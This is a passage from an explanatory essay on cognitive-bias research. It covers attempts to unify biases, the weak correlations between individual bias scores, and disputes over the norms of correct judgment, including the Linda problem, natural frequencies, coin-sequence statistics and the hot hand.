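Two recent meta-analyses disagree about how much lower lambda should be. Alexander Brown and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and got an average of 1.96. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart (2024) reanalyzed individual choices from a smaller set of studies and got 1.31. The woman in the earlier example turned down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. If, apart from loss aversion, she values money in proportion to its amount, she should refuse the bet when her lambda is above 1.5 and accept it when her lambda is below 1.5. Her refusal would therefore be typical if the average is 1.96 but unusual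 if it is 1.31.

Lambda may also depend on the bets people are offered rather than being a fixed trait. In experiments by Walasek and Stewart (2015), people showed the usual loss aversion when possible gains ran up to $40 and losses only to $20. It disappeared when the two ranges were equal and reversed when the losses had the wider range. This suggests that people partly judge a loss by comparing it with the other losses on offer. An average over many experiments therefore depends on which bets the experimenters chose.

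### Seventeen biases from six beliefs

Even if every listed bias replicated, several names could still describe one process. Hilbert tried to explain at least eight biases with a single theory of noisy memory. In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) argue that 17 biases are forms of confirmation bias, by which they mean the tendency to process information in line with what one already believes. The biases differ in the belief involved and in what the experimenter measures.

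| Basic belief | Biases |
|---|---|
| My experience is a reasonable reference | Spotlight effect, illusion of transparency, illusory transparency of intention, false consensus, social projection |
| I make correct assessments of the world | Bias blind spot, hostile media bias |
| I am good | Better-than-average effect, self-serving bias |
| My group is a reasonable reference | Ethnocentric bias, in-group projection |
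| My group is good | In-group bias, ultimate attribution error, linguistic intergroup bias, intergroup sensitivity effect |
| People's attributes, not their circumstances, shape outcomes | Fundamental attribution error, outcome bias |

The spotlight effect is the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice about oneself. In a well-known experiment by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues, students had to enter a room in an embarrassing T-shirt. They guessed that nearly half of the people there would be able to say who was pictured on it, but only about a quarter could. On Oeberst and Imhoff's account, the error arises in these steps:

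1. The student is acutely aware of the shirt and takes this experience as a guide to what others experience.
2. The student therefore asks "How many of them noticed my shirt?" rather than "What are they paying attention to?"
3. A glance or a smile looks like a sign that somebody noticed. The people who carry on talking count for less.
4. The estimate ends up too close to the student's own awareness of the shirt.

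The same steps produce the illusion of transparency if the student is nervous instead of badly dressed. A nervous speaker might notice their own fast speech, ignore their steady hands, and conclude that the audience can tell they are nervous. Oeberst and Imhoff acknowledge that this resembles anchoring on one's own experience and adjusting too little, but they think their version also explains why people start from their own experience.

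Bias blind spot, the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself, comes from the second belief. People who assume that their own judgments are correct must also assume that those judgments are unbiased. They don't make the same assumption about other people's judgments, so they expect more bias in them.

Hostile media bias follows from the same assumption. Suppose two supporters of opposing football teams read the same match report. Each finds that it differs from what they saw and, being sure of what they saw, concludes that the reporter favours the other team.

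Oeberst and Imhoff think people can reach these conclusions without wanting to feel superior. Most everyday expectations are right. Night follows day, and the keys are usually where one left them. A person could generalise from thousands of such successes to the belief "I make correct assessments". Nobody experiences other people's successes as directly, so the belief does not extend to them.

Some of the beliefs in this account come close to restating the biases they are supposed to explain. "My group is good" nearly describes in-group bias. The account explains more when one belief leads to errors that look different, as with bias blind spot and hostile media bias. But it does not cover most of the list. Oeberst and Imhoff say they do not deal with the heuristics of 1974, and even if all 17 of their biases were among the 221 and turned out to be one, 205 entries would remain.

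When people deliberately look for arguments against their view, they show less confirmation bias, anchoring and hindsight bias. This fits the idea that these biases share a cause, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because one remedy can reduce errors that have different causes. Checking a bill twice, for example, catches both misread prices and bad addition.

### The coherence account

A second attempt at unification appeared the same year. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, trace biases to the mind's tendency to make beliefs, feelings and goals fit together. They picture these as points in a network, with positive links between those that support each other and negative links between those that conflict. The more strongly a person holds a belief, feeling or goal, the more active its point is. Activity passes along the links in both directions until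 the network settles.

A simplified example shows what the two directions do. A juror rates the reliability of a witness at 0.4 and the truth of an alibi at 0.2, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The evidence affects the juror's belief in guilt, and that belief affects the evidence in turn:

- guilt = 0.5 × (witness − alibi)
- witness = 0.4 + 0.5 × guilt
- alibi = 0.2 − 0.5 × guilt

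Guilt starts at 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1. This raises the witness to 0.45 and lowers the alibi to 0.15, which raises guilt to 0.15, and so on. The network settles with the witness at 0.5, the alibi at 0.1 and guilt at 0.2, so the juror's belief in guilt has doubled without any new evidence.

If the juror also dislikes the defendant, and this adds 0.2 to the first line, the network settles with guilt at 0.6, the witness at 0.7 and the alibi at −0.1. The dislike has made the witness seem more reliable and the alibi seem false, although it has no logical connection with either. Simon and Read use the term "attractor" for a strong belief, feeling or goal that pulls the rest of the network towards it. They explain confirmation bias, hindsight bias, the halo effect and motivated reasoning, among others, in this way.

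This kind of reasoning breaks what they call the norm of directionality, that evidence should shape conclusions and not the reverse. But they think the process usually helps people reach sensible conclusions from confusing information, and goes wrong only when something inappropriate dominates the network.

Simon and Read explicitly take the published findings on biases as given. If one of those findings fails to replicate, their framework will have explained an effect that does not occur. A network with enough adjustable links could probably fit many patterns of results, including false ones, so the theory's breadth isn't much evidence for it unless researchers set the links in advance.

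### What would tell the two accounts apart

Simon and Read welcomed Oeberst and Imhoff's proposal but thought it too narrow. They argued that it leaves out emotion and understates the role of motivation, although people plainly want beliefs such as "I am good" to be true. They also objected that it considers only one belief and one new piece of information at a time, and that it does not describe a mechanism.

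Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025) replied in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*. They agreed that the accounts are compatible, and warned that psychologists might be using two labels for one thing. They suggested that their own process could be a special case of the one Simon and Read describe, with the belief influencing the information but not the reverse. In Simon and Read's account, the information can also change the belief.

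To see which happens, an experimenter has to measure people's beliefs and their opinion of the evidence both before and after they consider it. Oeberst and colleagues point out that most studies have measured only the beliefs or only the opinions of the evidence. They predict that the stronger a belief is, the more it will distort people's opinion of the evidence and the less it will change. Simon and Read also expect strong beliefs to resist change, so this result would not favour either account.

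Weak beliefs make a better test of the two accounts. Oeberst and colleagues predict that even a belief an experimenter has just suggested will distort information while changing little, as long as it doesn't conflict with an earlier belief or clear evidence. On the coherence account, mixed evidence should also change the belief, because weak beliefs are easy to change.

Existing studies only partly fit the prediction. Christoph Engel and Glöckner (2013) asked people to play a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, and they came to interpret the same mixed evidence in favour of their assigned side, as Oeberst and colleagues would expect. But when Lars Hall and colleagues (2012) secretly reversed people's answers to a political questionnaire, many people then defended the opposite of what they had said. According to the prediction, they should have kept their earlier belief instead of defending the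 suggested one. Oeberst and colleagues admit that this challenges their reasoning, though they suspect that some people were just trying to make sense of an awkward situation.

Evidence that information about one matter affects judgments about an unrelated one would support Simon and Read's view. For example, if learning something bad about a defendant's character changes how jurors read an unrelated point of law, a single belief acting on a single piece of information doesn't explain the change very well. Simon and Read report that several research groups have found such effects.

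Oeberst and Imhoff make more specific predictions about their six beliefs. People who deliberately question whether their own experience is a good guide to others should show less of all five biases in the first row of the table. People should also favour groups they don't belong to if they believe those groups are good. Biases that share a belief should correlate, so someone with a strong spotlight effect should also tend to show strong false consensus. The coherence account gives no particular reason for biases to cluster under those six headings.

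### Whether people who show one bias show others

Predrag Teovanović, Goran Knežević and Lazar Stankov (2015) tested 243 students for seven biases: anchoring, belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable), overconfidence, hindsight bias, base-rate neglect, outcome bias and the sunk cost effect. The group as a whole showed all seven, but students' scores on the different tests were only weakly correlated, with every correlation below 0.20. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations, produced two factors, but the researchers doubted that these would hold up.

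Balazs Aczel and colleagues (2015) found that even problems designed to test the same bias can give inconsistent results. They wrote two versions of a questionnaire with 13 bias tasks and gave them to 1,279 people. The tasks had low internal consistency, and the two versions produced different factors. In a second study, with 527 people, they used three published examples of each of seven biases, and again could not treat the examples as interchangeable. If the people who show a bias on one standard problem are not the same people who show it on another, a weak correlation between two different biases is hard to interpret.

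Scores that combine many tasks have shown more of a link between the biases. Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich (2011) added up people's results on 15 tasks from the heuristics-and-biases program. The total correlated at 0.49 with scores on a short test made up of the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones. Some people are evidently better than others at avoiding errors across many problems, perhaps because they check their first answers. But the errors need not have one cause, since a careful person could avoid several unrelated mistakes.

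#### Why weak correlations can mislead

A test's reliability is the extent to which it gives the same person a similar score each time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unreliable tests hide relationships, as a standard formula shows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two biases truly correlate at 0.8 but each test has a reliability of only 0.3, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

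Bias scores are prone to low reliability because many of them are differences between two answers, such as a person's responses to the same choice worded as a gain and as a loss. Suppose each answer has a reliability of 0.8, the two correlate at 0.7, and both vary equally. The reliability of the difference is then (0.8 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 0.33. Subtracting removes most of the stable differences between people but leaves the random error. Many classic experiments produce no individual scores because each person sees only one version of the problem.

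Unreliable tests can't fully explain the low correlations that Teovanović and his colleagues found. All their tests except the one for hindsight bias had reliabilities above 0.70. A correlation of 0.20 between two such tests would correspond to a true correlation of at most 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or 0.29. This is good evidence that no single trait accounts for most of the differences in bias between people.

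Low correlations between people's scores on different biases are weak evidence against a shared mechanism. If the mechanism worked equally strongly in everyone, there would be no individual differences to correlate, however large the biases were. Scores also depend on what people know. Someone who has memorised the height of Everest won't be influenced by an anchor when estimating it, but may be easily influenced when estimating the population of Chicago. A person's scores can therefore differ between tasks even when the process is the same, so these correlations can't establish how many processes there are.

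People can differ widely in their biases even when the group average shows little bias. In *Belief Bias Identification* (2024, revised March 2026), Gonzalez-Fernandez measured several errors that people make when they update probabilities. Each error appeared in some individuals, and certain errors tended to occur together. Most of them cancelled out across the group because people erred in opposite directions, for example through optimism and pessimism. Base-rate neglect was the main error that remained.

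No battery has yet properly tested Oeberst and Imhoff's grouping. Of the seven biases that Teovanović and his colleagues measured, only outcome bias is among the 17 in Oeberst and Imhoff's table. The closest evidence concerns bias blind spot, for which Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) developed a reliable questionnaire. People who scored high on it were more likely to ignore advice, as one would expect of people who trust their own assessments. But their scores were largely unrelated to general decision-making ability. This fits poorly with Oeberst and Imhoff's view that believing one's assessments are correct strengthens other biases too, although the ability tests mostly covered biases outside their table. A direct test would give the same people several problems for each of the 17 biases, enough to make the score for each bias reliable.

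## Disputes over the standard of correct judgment

A replication can confirm that people keep giving the same answers, but it can't show that those answers are wrong. Psychologists who conclude from such experiments that people reason badly rely on an argument like this one:

1. The problem has a correct answer.
2. The participants understood the question.
3. Most of them missed the correct answer in the same direction.
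4. Therefore their reasoning is faulty.

Critics have asked whether the question in an experiment has a correct answer, whether the experimenters worked it out properly, and whether participants read the question as intended. Even if all three are true, wrong answers may not show that participants reason badly, because an awkward presentation can mislead people who reason well.

### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

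L. Jonathan Cohen, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that experiments could not show people to be irrational. His article, "Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?", appeared in Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1981) with 29 commentaries, including ones by Kahneman and Tversky.

Cohen argued that people justify a rule of reasoning by consulting their intuitions about particular cases and working them into a consistent system. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason has to start from the same intuitions. Since the standard for correct reasoning and the ability to reason have the same source, the ability can't fall short of the standard. Cohen treated mistakes as lapses in using that ability, much as linguists don't conclude from a tired speaker's garbled sentences that the speaker doesn't know the language.

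The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already objected to this way of justifying rules, because some people's settled intuitions support the gambler's fallacy and it would be odd to call the fallacy justified for them. Cohen's argument also defends only people's underlying ability to reason, and a doctor who regularly misjudges test results harms patients even if that ability is perfect.

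Cohen also disputed particular norms. He imagined a patient who has either disease A or disease B, which are equally deadly and need different treatments. A is 19 times as common as B. The patient's test result is B, and the test is correct for 80 percent of patients with either disease. Bayes' rule gives odds of 19 × 0.2 to 1 × 0.8, or 19 to 4, in favour of A. Cohen thought the patient should ignore how common the diseases are and choose the treatment for B, because the test result is about this patient and the base rate is only about the population.

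Most patients who followed this advice would get the wrong treatment. Of 1,000 such patients, 950 have A and 50 have B. The test result is B for 190 of those with A and 40 of those with B. If all 230 followed Cohen's advice, 190 would be treated for the wrong disease. A patient who had reason to think they were unlike the others could fairly set the base rate aside, but Cohen's patient has no such reason.

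#### The probability of a single event

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors don't violate probability theory. Many statisticians, known as frequentists, define probability as how often something happens over a long series of cases. For them, a question about the probability that one particular woman works in a bank has no correct answer, so no response to it can be an error.

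Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that ordinary people don't talk this way. They argued that anyone who gave a 99 percent chance both to an event and to its opposite would be making a mistake, and that a given person is plainly less likely to die within a week than within a year.

Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* with the example of a patient on the verge of death. A sensible person might take the question to mean next week or the rest of the year, and so say that this patient is more likely to die within a week. That may be so, but it is a different objection. If people can answer sensibly once they have settled what the question means, questions about single events aren't meaningless.

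The objection about single events also does not apply to most of the biases in the 1974 article. Kahneman and Tversky counted twelve biases there and said that two concerned single events. Gigerenzer counted thirteen, five of which included an example of a single event. Some of the biases concern quantities with a definite value, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations or the number of women on a recorded list of names.

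#### Choosing the right calculation

Gigerenzer had a better case when he complained that experimenters pick a formula before examining the situation. He praised the psychologist Michael Birnbaum for asking how the witness in the cab problem would behave. The usual solution assumes that the witness is as accurate on the street as in the court's test. But a witness who knows that most cabs are Blue might say "Green" only when very sure.

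If this witness recognises 60 percent of Green cabs and mistakes only 5 percent of Blue ones for Green, the testimony multiplies the odds that the cab was Green by 12 instead of 4, raising them from 15:85 to 180:85. The probability that the cab was Green is then 68 percent, much closer to people's typical answer of 80 percent than to the usual solution of 41 percent.

The objection shows that the experimenters' 41 percent depends on an assumption they didn't state. It doesn't show that the participants were right, since there is no evidence that they reasoned like this. The study of engineers and lawyers is less open to this objection because its norm holds however people interpret the descriptions, but it requires participants to believe that the experimenters picked the descriptions at random. People relied more on the base rate when Gigerenzer and two colleagues let them draw the descriptions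 themselves, though all six informative descriptions still produced errors of 7 to 16 percentage points in the predicted direction.

### The Linda problem

The longest argument about norms concerns a problem about a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

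Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. But Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so people who judge by resemblance should rate the second as more probable, and most did. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy and tried, in what they described as "increasingly desperate manipulations", to make people see the rule.

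| Version of the problem | Participants | Share who preferred "bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 undergraduates without training in statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose between the two statements alone | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both, with the first reworded as "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
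| Choose one to bet on, for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the two original statements | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

They also wrote an argument for each answer. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Of 58 students, 65 percent found the argument from resemblance more convincing. When another version described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

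#### Did people misread it?

Someone who sees the two statements side by side may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. On that reading, it is reasonable to judge the other statement more probable. Gigerenzer cites studies in which 20 to 50 percent of participants seemed to read it this way. Another 10 to 20 percent seemed to take "bank teller and feminist" to mean that if Linda is a bank teller, she is a feminist. Even the highest of these figures add up to 70 percent, less than the 85 percent who made the error.

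Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the first misreading. They gave 103 doctors descriptions of patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank how likely various symptoms were to be among those the patient had. On average, 91 percent of the rankings rated the combination of a typical symptom and an unlikely one as more probable than the unlikely one alone. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 doctors said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

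The word "probable" is a harder problem. Gigerenzer points out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* also gives it meanings such as "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth". The description of Linda as a feminist bank teller is plausible in the way a detailed story is. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that participants infer such nonmathematical meanings from the context, and that doing so is intelligent behaviour, not an error.

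A bet avoids the word. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which someone would roll 20 times. Participants picked a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls. Two of the choices were:

- red, green, red, red, red
- green, red, green, red, red, red

The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't appear unless the shorter one does too. But it has a larger share of green, which makes it look more like the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence. They can't have misread "probable" or "and", because the description of the choice used neither word.

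Later experimenters used bets and tried to remove the other ambiguities. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, found that people made the error as often with bets as with questions about probability. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), in *A different conjunction fallacy*, worded their bets to discourage reading "p" as "p and not q", and people still made the error frequently. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that people made fewer errors when paid for correct answers, and fewer still when they could discuss the problem in groups. Misreading therefore explains some of the errors in the original problem, but not all of them. Some people can also correct themselves if they have a reason to think again.

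#### Asking how many

Tversky and Kahneman found in 1983 that asking for counts instead of percentages greatly reduces the error. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65 percent of people gave the second a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fit each description, 25 percent did. Reversing the order of the questions brought this down to 11 percent. According to Gigerenzer, asking for counts in the Linda problem reduces the error rate from about 85 percent to 20 percent or less.

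Gigerenzer took such results as evidence that people handle frequencies much better than single events. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people who picture 100 men can see that the men who are over 55 and have had heart attacks are part of the group who have had heart attacks. If so, counting should help only those who see both questions.

For their 1996 article, Kahneman and Tversky asked students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. Of the 36 students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, 64 percent obeyed the rule that the second number cannot exceed the first. Other students estimated only one of the two. Their median estimate was 13 to 20 for bank tellers but more than 50 for feminist bank tellers, so thinking about frequencies had not prevented the error.

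Gigerenzer objected that nobody in those two groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky replied that this was like saying a drug trial proves nothing because no patient took both drugs. They are right that the difference between the two medians needs explaining, and that both can't be accurate. But this is a weaker kind of error than contradicting oneself, because a student who estimated 60 feminist bank tellers might have estimated 100 bank tellers if asked.

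#### Experiments by both sides

Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer's co-author, thought the word "and" had misled the separate groups. "We invited friends and colleagues" means that everyone in either category got an invitation, and students might likewise have counted all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes three experiments in which each participant judged only one of the key categories, though some also judged other categories, such as high school teachers.

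| Average estimate out of 100 women like Linda | With one other category | With no other category | With five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| Feminist bank tellers | 32.3 | not tested | not tested |

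Hertwig had expected the wording "and are" to remove the effect, but it did so only when participants judged no other categories. The phrase "feminist bank tellers" also produced the effect, although it contains no "and" to misread. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause. Kahneman accepted that people sometimes don't judge by resemblance, and admitted that the result without other categories had completely surprised him. He later suggested that people read a category more carefully when it is the only one they judge.

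A second story, about an artistic man named James, showed no effect in the first experiment but a clear one in the third. Critics can fairly say that the size of the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on the details of the task. But they haven't shown that the conjunction rule is the wrong norm, and few participants seem to think it is. When the experimenters explained the rule, most untrained students who had broken it did not try to defend their answers.

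### When the format is at fault

Conditional probabilities are difficult for a reason that has little to do with the norm. In the disease example, 10 percent of people were ill, and the test was right for 90 percent of both the ill and the healthy. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a person with a positive result is ill:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5

With natural frequencies, the calculation is 9 ÷ (9 + 9). The reader no longer has to weight each rate by the size of its group, because the two counts already reflect that there are nine times as many healthy people as ill ones. Gigerenzer points out that these counts also match what a doctor would tally from experience.

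The difference is larger when a disease is rare. Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave gynaecologists a problem in which 1 percent of women have breast cancer, the test detects 90 percent of cancers, and 9 percent of healthy women also test positive. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those 10 test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so a woman with a positive result has a 9 in 98 chance of having cancer, or about 9 percent. Most of the gynaecologists first picked an answer that was far too high.

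Their improvement from 21 to 87 percent correct came after training, so it doesn't measure the effect of the format alone. Final-year medical students improved from 23 to 88 percent after teaching. In one of Gigerenzer's studies, people without training reasoned correctly in about half of cases when given natural frequencies, roughly three times as often as when given probabilities.

Frequencies that people observe for themselves don't always help either. In a study by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower (1988), participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned after each one whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Kahneman and Tversky reported that participants ignored this in their later estimates. Gigerenzer replied that Gluck and Bower had described the base rate as underused, not ignored, and that a later replication found no conclusive evidence of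 neglect.

The experiments on format show that people are capable of Bayesian reasoning, but the original answers were still wrong. Patients and doctors often see test results as percentages, and those who mistake a 9 percent risk for a 90 percent one are making an error, even if they would judge the risk correctly if they saw counts instead.

### Coin sequences and the statistics of short runs

Sometimes the experimenters may have got the statistics wrong. Many people think that tossing a coin is more likely to produce HHT than HHH (H for heads, T for tails). Psychologists have often called this an error because each has a probability of 1/8. But Gigerenzer, drawing on work by Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren, asks which is more likely to turn up somewhere in *four* tosses. There are 16 equally likely sequences:

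| Sequence | Contains HHH | Contains HHT | Heads among the tosses that follow two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHHH | yes | no | 2 of 2 |
| HHHT | yes | yes | 1 of 2 |
| HHTH | no | yes | 0 of 1 |
| HHTT | no | yes | 0 of 1 |
| THHH | yes | no | 1 of 1 |
| THHT | no | yes | 0 of 1 |
| HTHH, HTHT, HTTH, HTTT, THTH, THTT, TTHH, TTHT, TTTH, TTTT | no | no | no such toss |

HHT turns up in four sequences in the table and HHH in only three, even though each pattern occurs four times. The difference arises because HHH, unlike HHT, can overlap with itself, and two of its occurrences are in the same sequence, HHHH.

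Because of the same bunching, HHH takes 14 tosses on average to appear, while HHT takes 8. In 20 tosses, HHHH appears at least once about 48 percent of the time and HHHT about 75 percent. Someone who wins $100 if HHHH appears in those 20 tosses and pays $100 if HHHT appears will therefore lose about $27 per game on average.

People who have watched many short stretches of coin tosses may well have noticed that HHT turns up in more of them than HHH does. But this doesn't help someone asked about a complete sequence. In exactly three tosses of a fair coin, HHH and HHT each have a one in eight chance.

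Kahneman and Tversky asked such a question in 1972. They told people that in 72 families with six children, the exact order of births was girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl, and asked how many families in the same survey had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The two orders are about equally likely, but 75 of 92 people thought the second was less common. Overlaps can't justify that answer, because a six-letter pattern can appear in only one place in a sequence of six births.

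They also don't justify the gambler's fallacy, as Gigerenzer acknowledges. After three heads, only the next toss is undecided, and HHHH and HHHT are equally likely. The objection therefore holds for vague questions about which pattern a person is more likely to see, but not for questions about a whole sequence or the next toss.

### The hot hand

Basketball fans commonly believe that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this belief in 1985. In their most controlled study, 26 Cornell University players each took 100 shots from a distance where they made about half. Only one player did significantly better after a run of hits. The researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion, and in 1996 Kahneman and Tversky were still citing the belief as an example of an error that experience doesn't correct.

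The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in the comparison and published their finding in full in 2018. The last column of the table shows how the mistake arises. Across all 16 sequences, four of the eight tosses that follow two heads are heads, so the chance is one half, as it should be. But a researcher who works out a percentage for each sequence and then averages them gets about 42, because the percentages for the first six rows are 100, 50, 0, 0, 100 and 0. The average is below 50 because HHHH contributes two of the four heads but counts as only one sequence.

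The bias is smaller in longer records but doesn't vanish. For 100 shots by a player with no hot hand and a 50% chance of making each shot, the expected percentage of hits after three hits in a row is about 46. By symmetry, the expected percentage after three misses is about 54. Gilovich and his colleagues assumed the two percentages would be equal for a player without a hot hand, but they should have expected the percentage after three hits to be about 8 points lower.

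Their players did about 3 percentage points better. Correcting for the bias raises the difference to about 11 percentage points. Gigerenzer notes that this is roughly the gap between the average three-point shooter and the best one in the NBA, the American professional league.

The correction is sound, but 26 players don't provide much data. David Ritzwoller and Joseph Romano (2022) reanalysed the shots with methods that avoid the bias and found clear evidence against randomness for just one player. They concluded that measuring the effect well would take much larger experiments. The average of 11 points could therefore be quite inaccurate.

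Fans may also be right that the hot hand exists but overestimate its size. Those questioned in 1985 thought that a player who makes half of all shots would make 61 percent after a hit and 42 percent after a miss. That 19-point gap after a single shot is larger than the corrected gap after three. The two aren't directly comparable, but one shot is weaker evidence of a player's form than three, which makes the fans' estimate look even more exaggerated. The original claim that fans were seeing patterns in pure chance no longer has good support.

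### Framing as information

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 percent of people are alive five years after an operation, or that 10 percent are dead. More patients agree to the operation when they hear the first version. Behavioural economists call this an error because the two statements are logically equivalent.

Gigerenzer argues that a patient can learn something from a surgeon's choice of words. Neither version includes the survival rate without the operation, which the patient needs to know. In experiments by Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003), 80 to 94 percent of speakers described survival when fewer patients survived without treatment. Speakers described deaths more often when more patients survived without it. A patient who hears "90 percent are alive" can therefore reasonably take it as a recommendation.

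He has a different explanation for the disease problem, in which 600 lives are at stake. The description of the risky programme includes both possible outcomes, but the description of the safe one includes only "200 people will be saved" or "400 people will die". Someone might take the first wording to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved, which would make the safe programme better than the gamble, since the gamble saves 200 on average. If they take the second to mean that at least 400 will die, the safe programme would be worse. People who read the options this way could make both usual choices without contradicting themselves.

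According to Gigerenzer, the framing effect disappeared in several studies that spelled out the safe option in full, as 200 saved and 400 not saved. But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) taught participants that the missing numbers were the remainder, then quizzed them to make sure they understood. These participants still showed strong framing effects. Besides removing an ambiguity, writing "400 will not be saved" puts a loss into the version about gains, which could by itself weaken the effect.

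Treating frames as information is a good defence of patients who respond to a surgeon's wording when the surgeon chose it for a reason. It is a weaker defence of people in an experiment who know exactly what both options mean, and it doesn't defend anyone who agrees that the two versions are identical but still chooses differently.

### Whether abler people follow the norms

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for a way to settle such disputes without choosing a philosophy of probability. In a 2000 article, they reasoned that if the norm was wrong, or if the experimenters had misunderstood sensible answers, more able people should be no more likely than others to give the supposedly correct answer.

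On most of their tasks, including the Linda problem, students who followed the norm had higher scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. But on the cab problem and others like it, students who gave the Bayesian answer did not have higher scores, which fits the complaint that the standard solution makes a doubtful assumption.

This evidence is useful, but it can't establish which answers are correct. People who do well on tests may just be better at working out what a tester wants, and those who write the tests mostly accept the same norms. Stanovich and West also found in 2008 that many biases, including anchoring, had little connection with SAT scores when different groups saw different versions of a problem. That is a poor reason to think a meaningless number should influence an estimate. Intelligence probably helps people notice a conflict between two answers, but not an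 influence they have no reason to suspect.

### How much of the quarrel was about words

Samuels and Stich (2004), in *Rationality and Psychology*, survey the debate over how rational ordinary people are. Two years earlier, they and Michael Bishop had argued that much of the debate was rhetorical. They separated each side's main claims from its more dramatic statements. Heuristics-and-biases researchers showed that people make systematic errors on many problems, while their critics showed that people do well on many others, especially those stated in frequencies. Both claims can be true. The two sides seemed to contradict each other mainly when one suggested that people lack the means to reason well, or when the other suggested that the errors had disappeared.

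The 1996 exchange supports this diagnosis. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that Gigerenzer would be right if he said that asking about frequencies *sometimes* reduces *some* errors. Gigerenzer replied that there was "no doubt" that judgments of frequency can also fail, and that the real question was why. Each side also accused the other of attacking a position nobody held.

But some disagreements are about facts. Gigerenzer attributes overconfidence to quizzes full of misleading questions, while Kahneman and Tversky point to studies in which people were overconfident about harder questions picked at random. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, describe an experiment in which people compared German cities. With randomly chosen pairs, they got 71.7 percent right and were 70.8 percent confident on average. With a selected set of questions, they got 52.9 percent right and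 were 66.7 percent confident.

The difficulty of the questions could explain that contrast, but the analysis of 130 studies took difficulty into account and found the same pattern. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that people are generally overconfident in quizzes. It is weaker against hindsight bias, which one study found for 42 percent of selected questions and 29 percent of representative ones. Even if the objection is correct, a surgeon who is 99 percent sure of each patient's recovery and right three times out of four is overconfident.

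## Whether biases are adaptive

Even when a judgment breaks a sound norm, the habit behind it may serve people well. For example, a hiker may jump back from a curved stick that looks like a snake, but the same habit could protect them from a real one. Many psychologists have defended biases in this way, though they use "adaptive" for several different claims.

| Claim | What it means for the hiker | Theory |
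|---|---|---|
| The heuristic is accurate on average | Most things that look like this on the path are snakes | Ecological rationality |
| The lean itself pays | Most are sticks, but a needless jump costs far less than a bite | Error management |
| The mind does its best with limited effort | A longer look would settle the matter but isn't worth the time | Resource rationality |
| Evolution selected the trait | People who jumped left more descendants | Evolutionary psychology |

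Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, evolution may have produced the reflex to jump away from snakes, even though the reflex never saves a hiker in New Zealand from a bite, because there are no land snakes there.

### Simple rules that predict well

Researchers who study ecological rationality ask which environments a heuristic works in. Gigerenzer and his research group developed the approach in the 1990s from Simon's work. They wrote their heuristics as exact steps that a computer could follow. Most of these heuristics are not the ones Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974.

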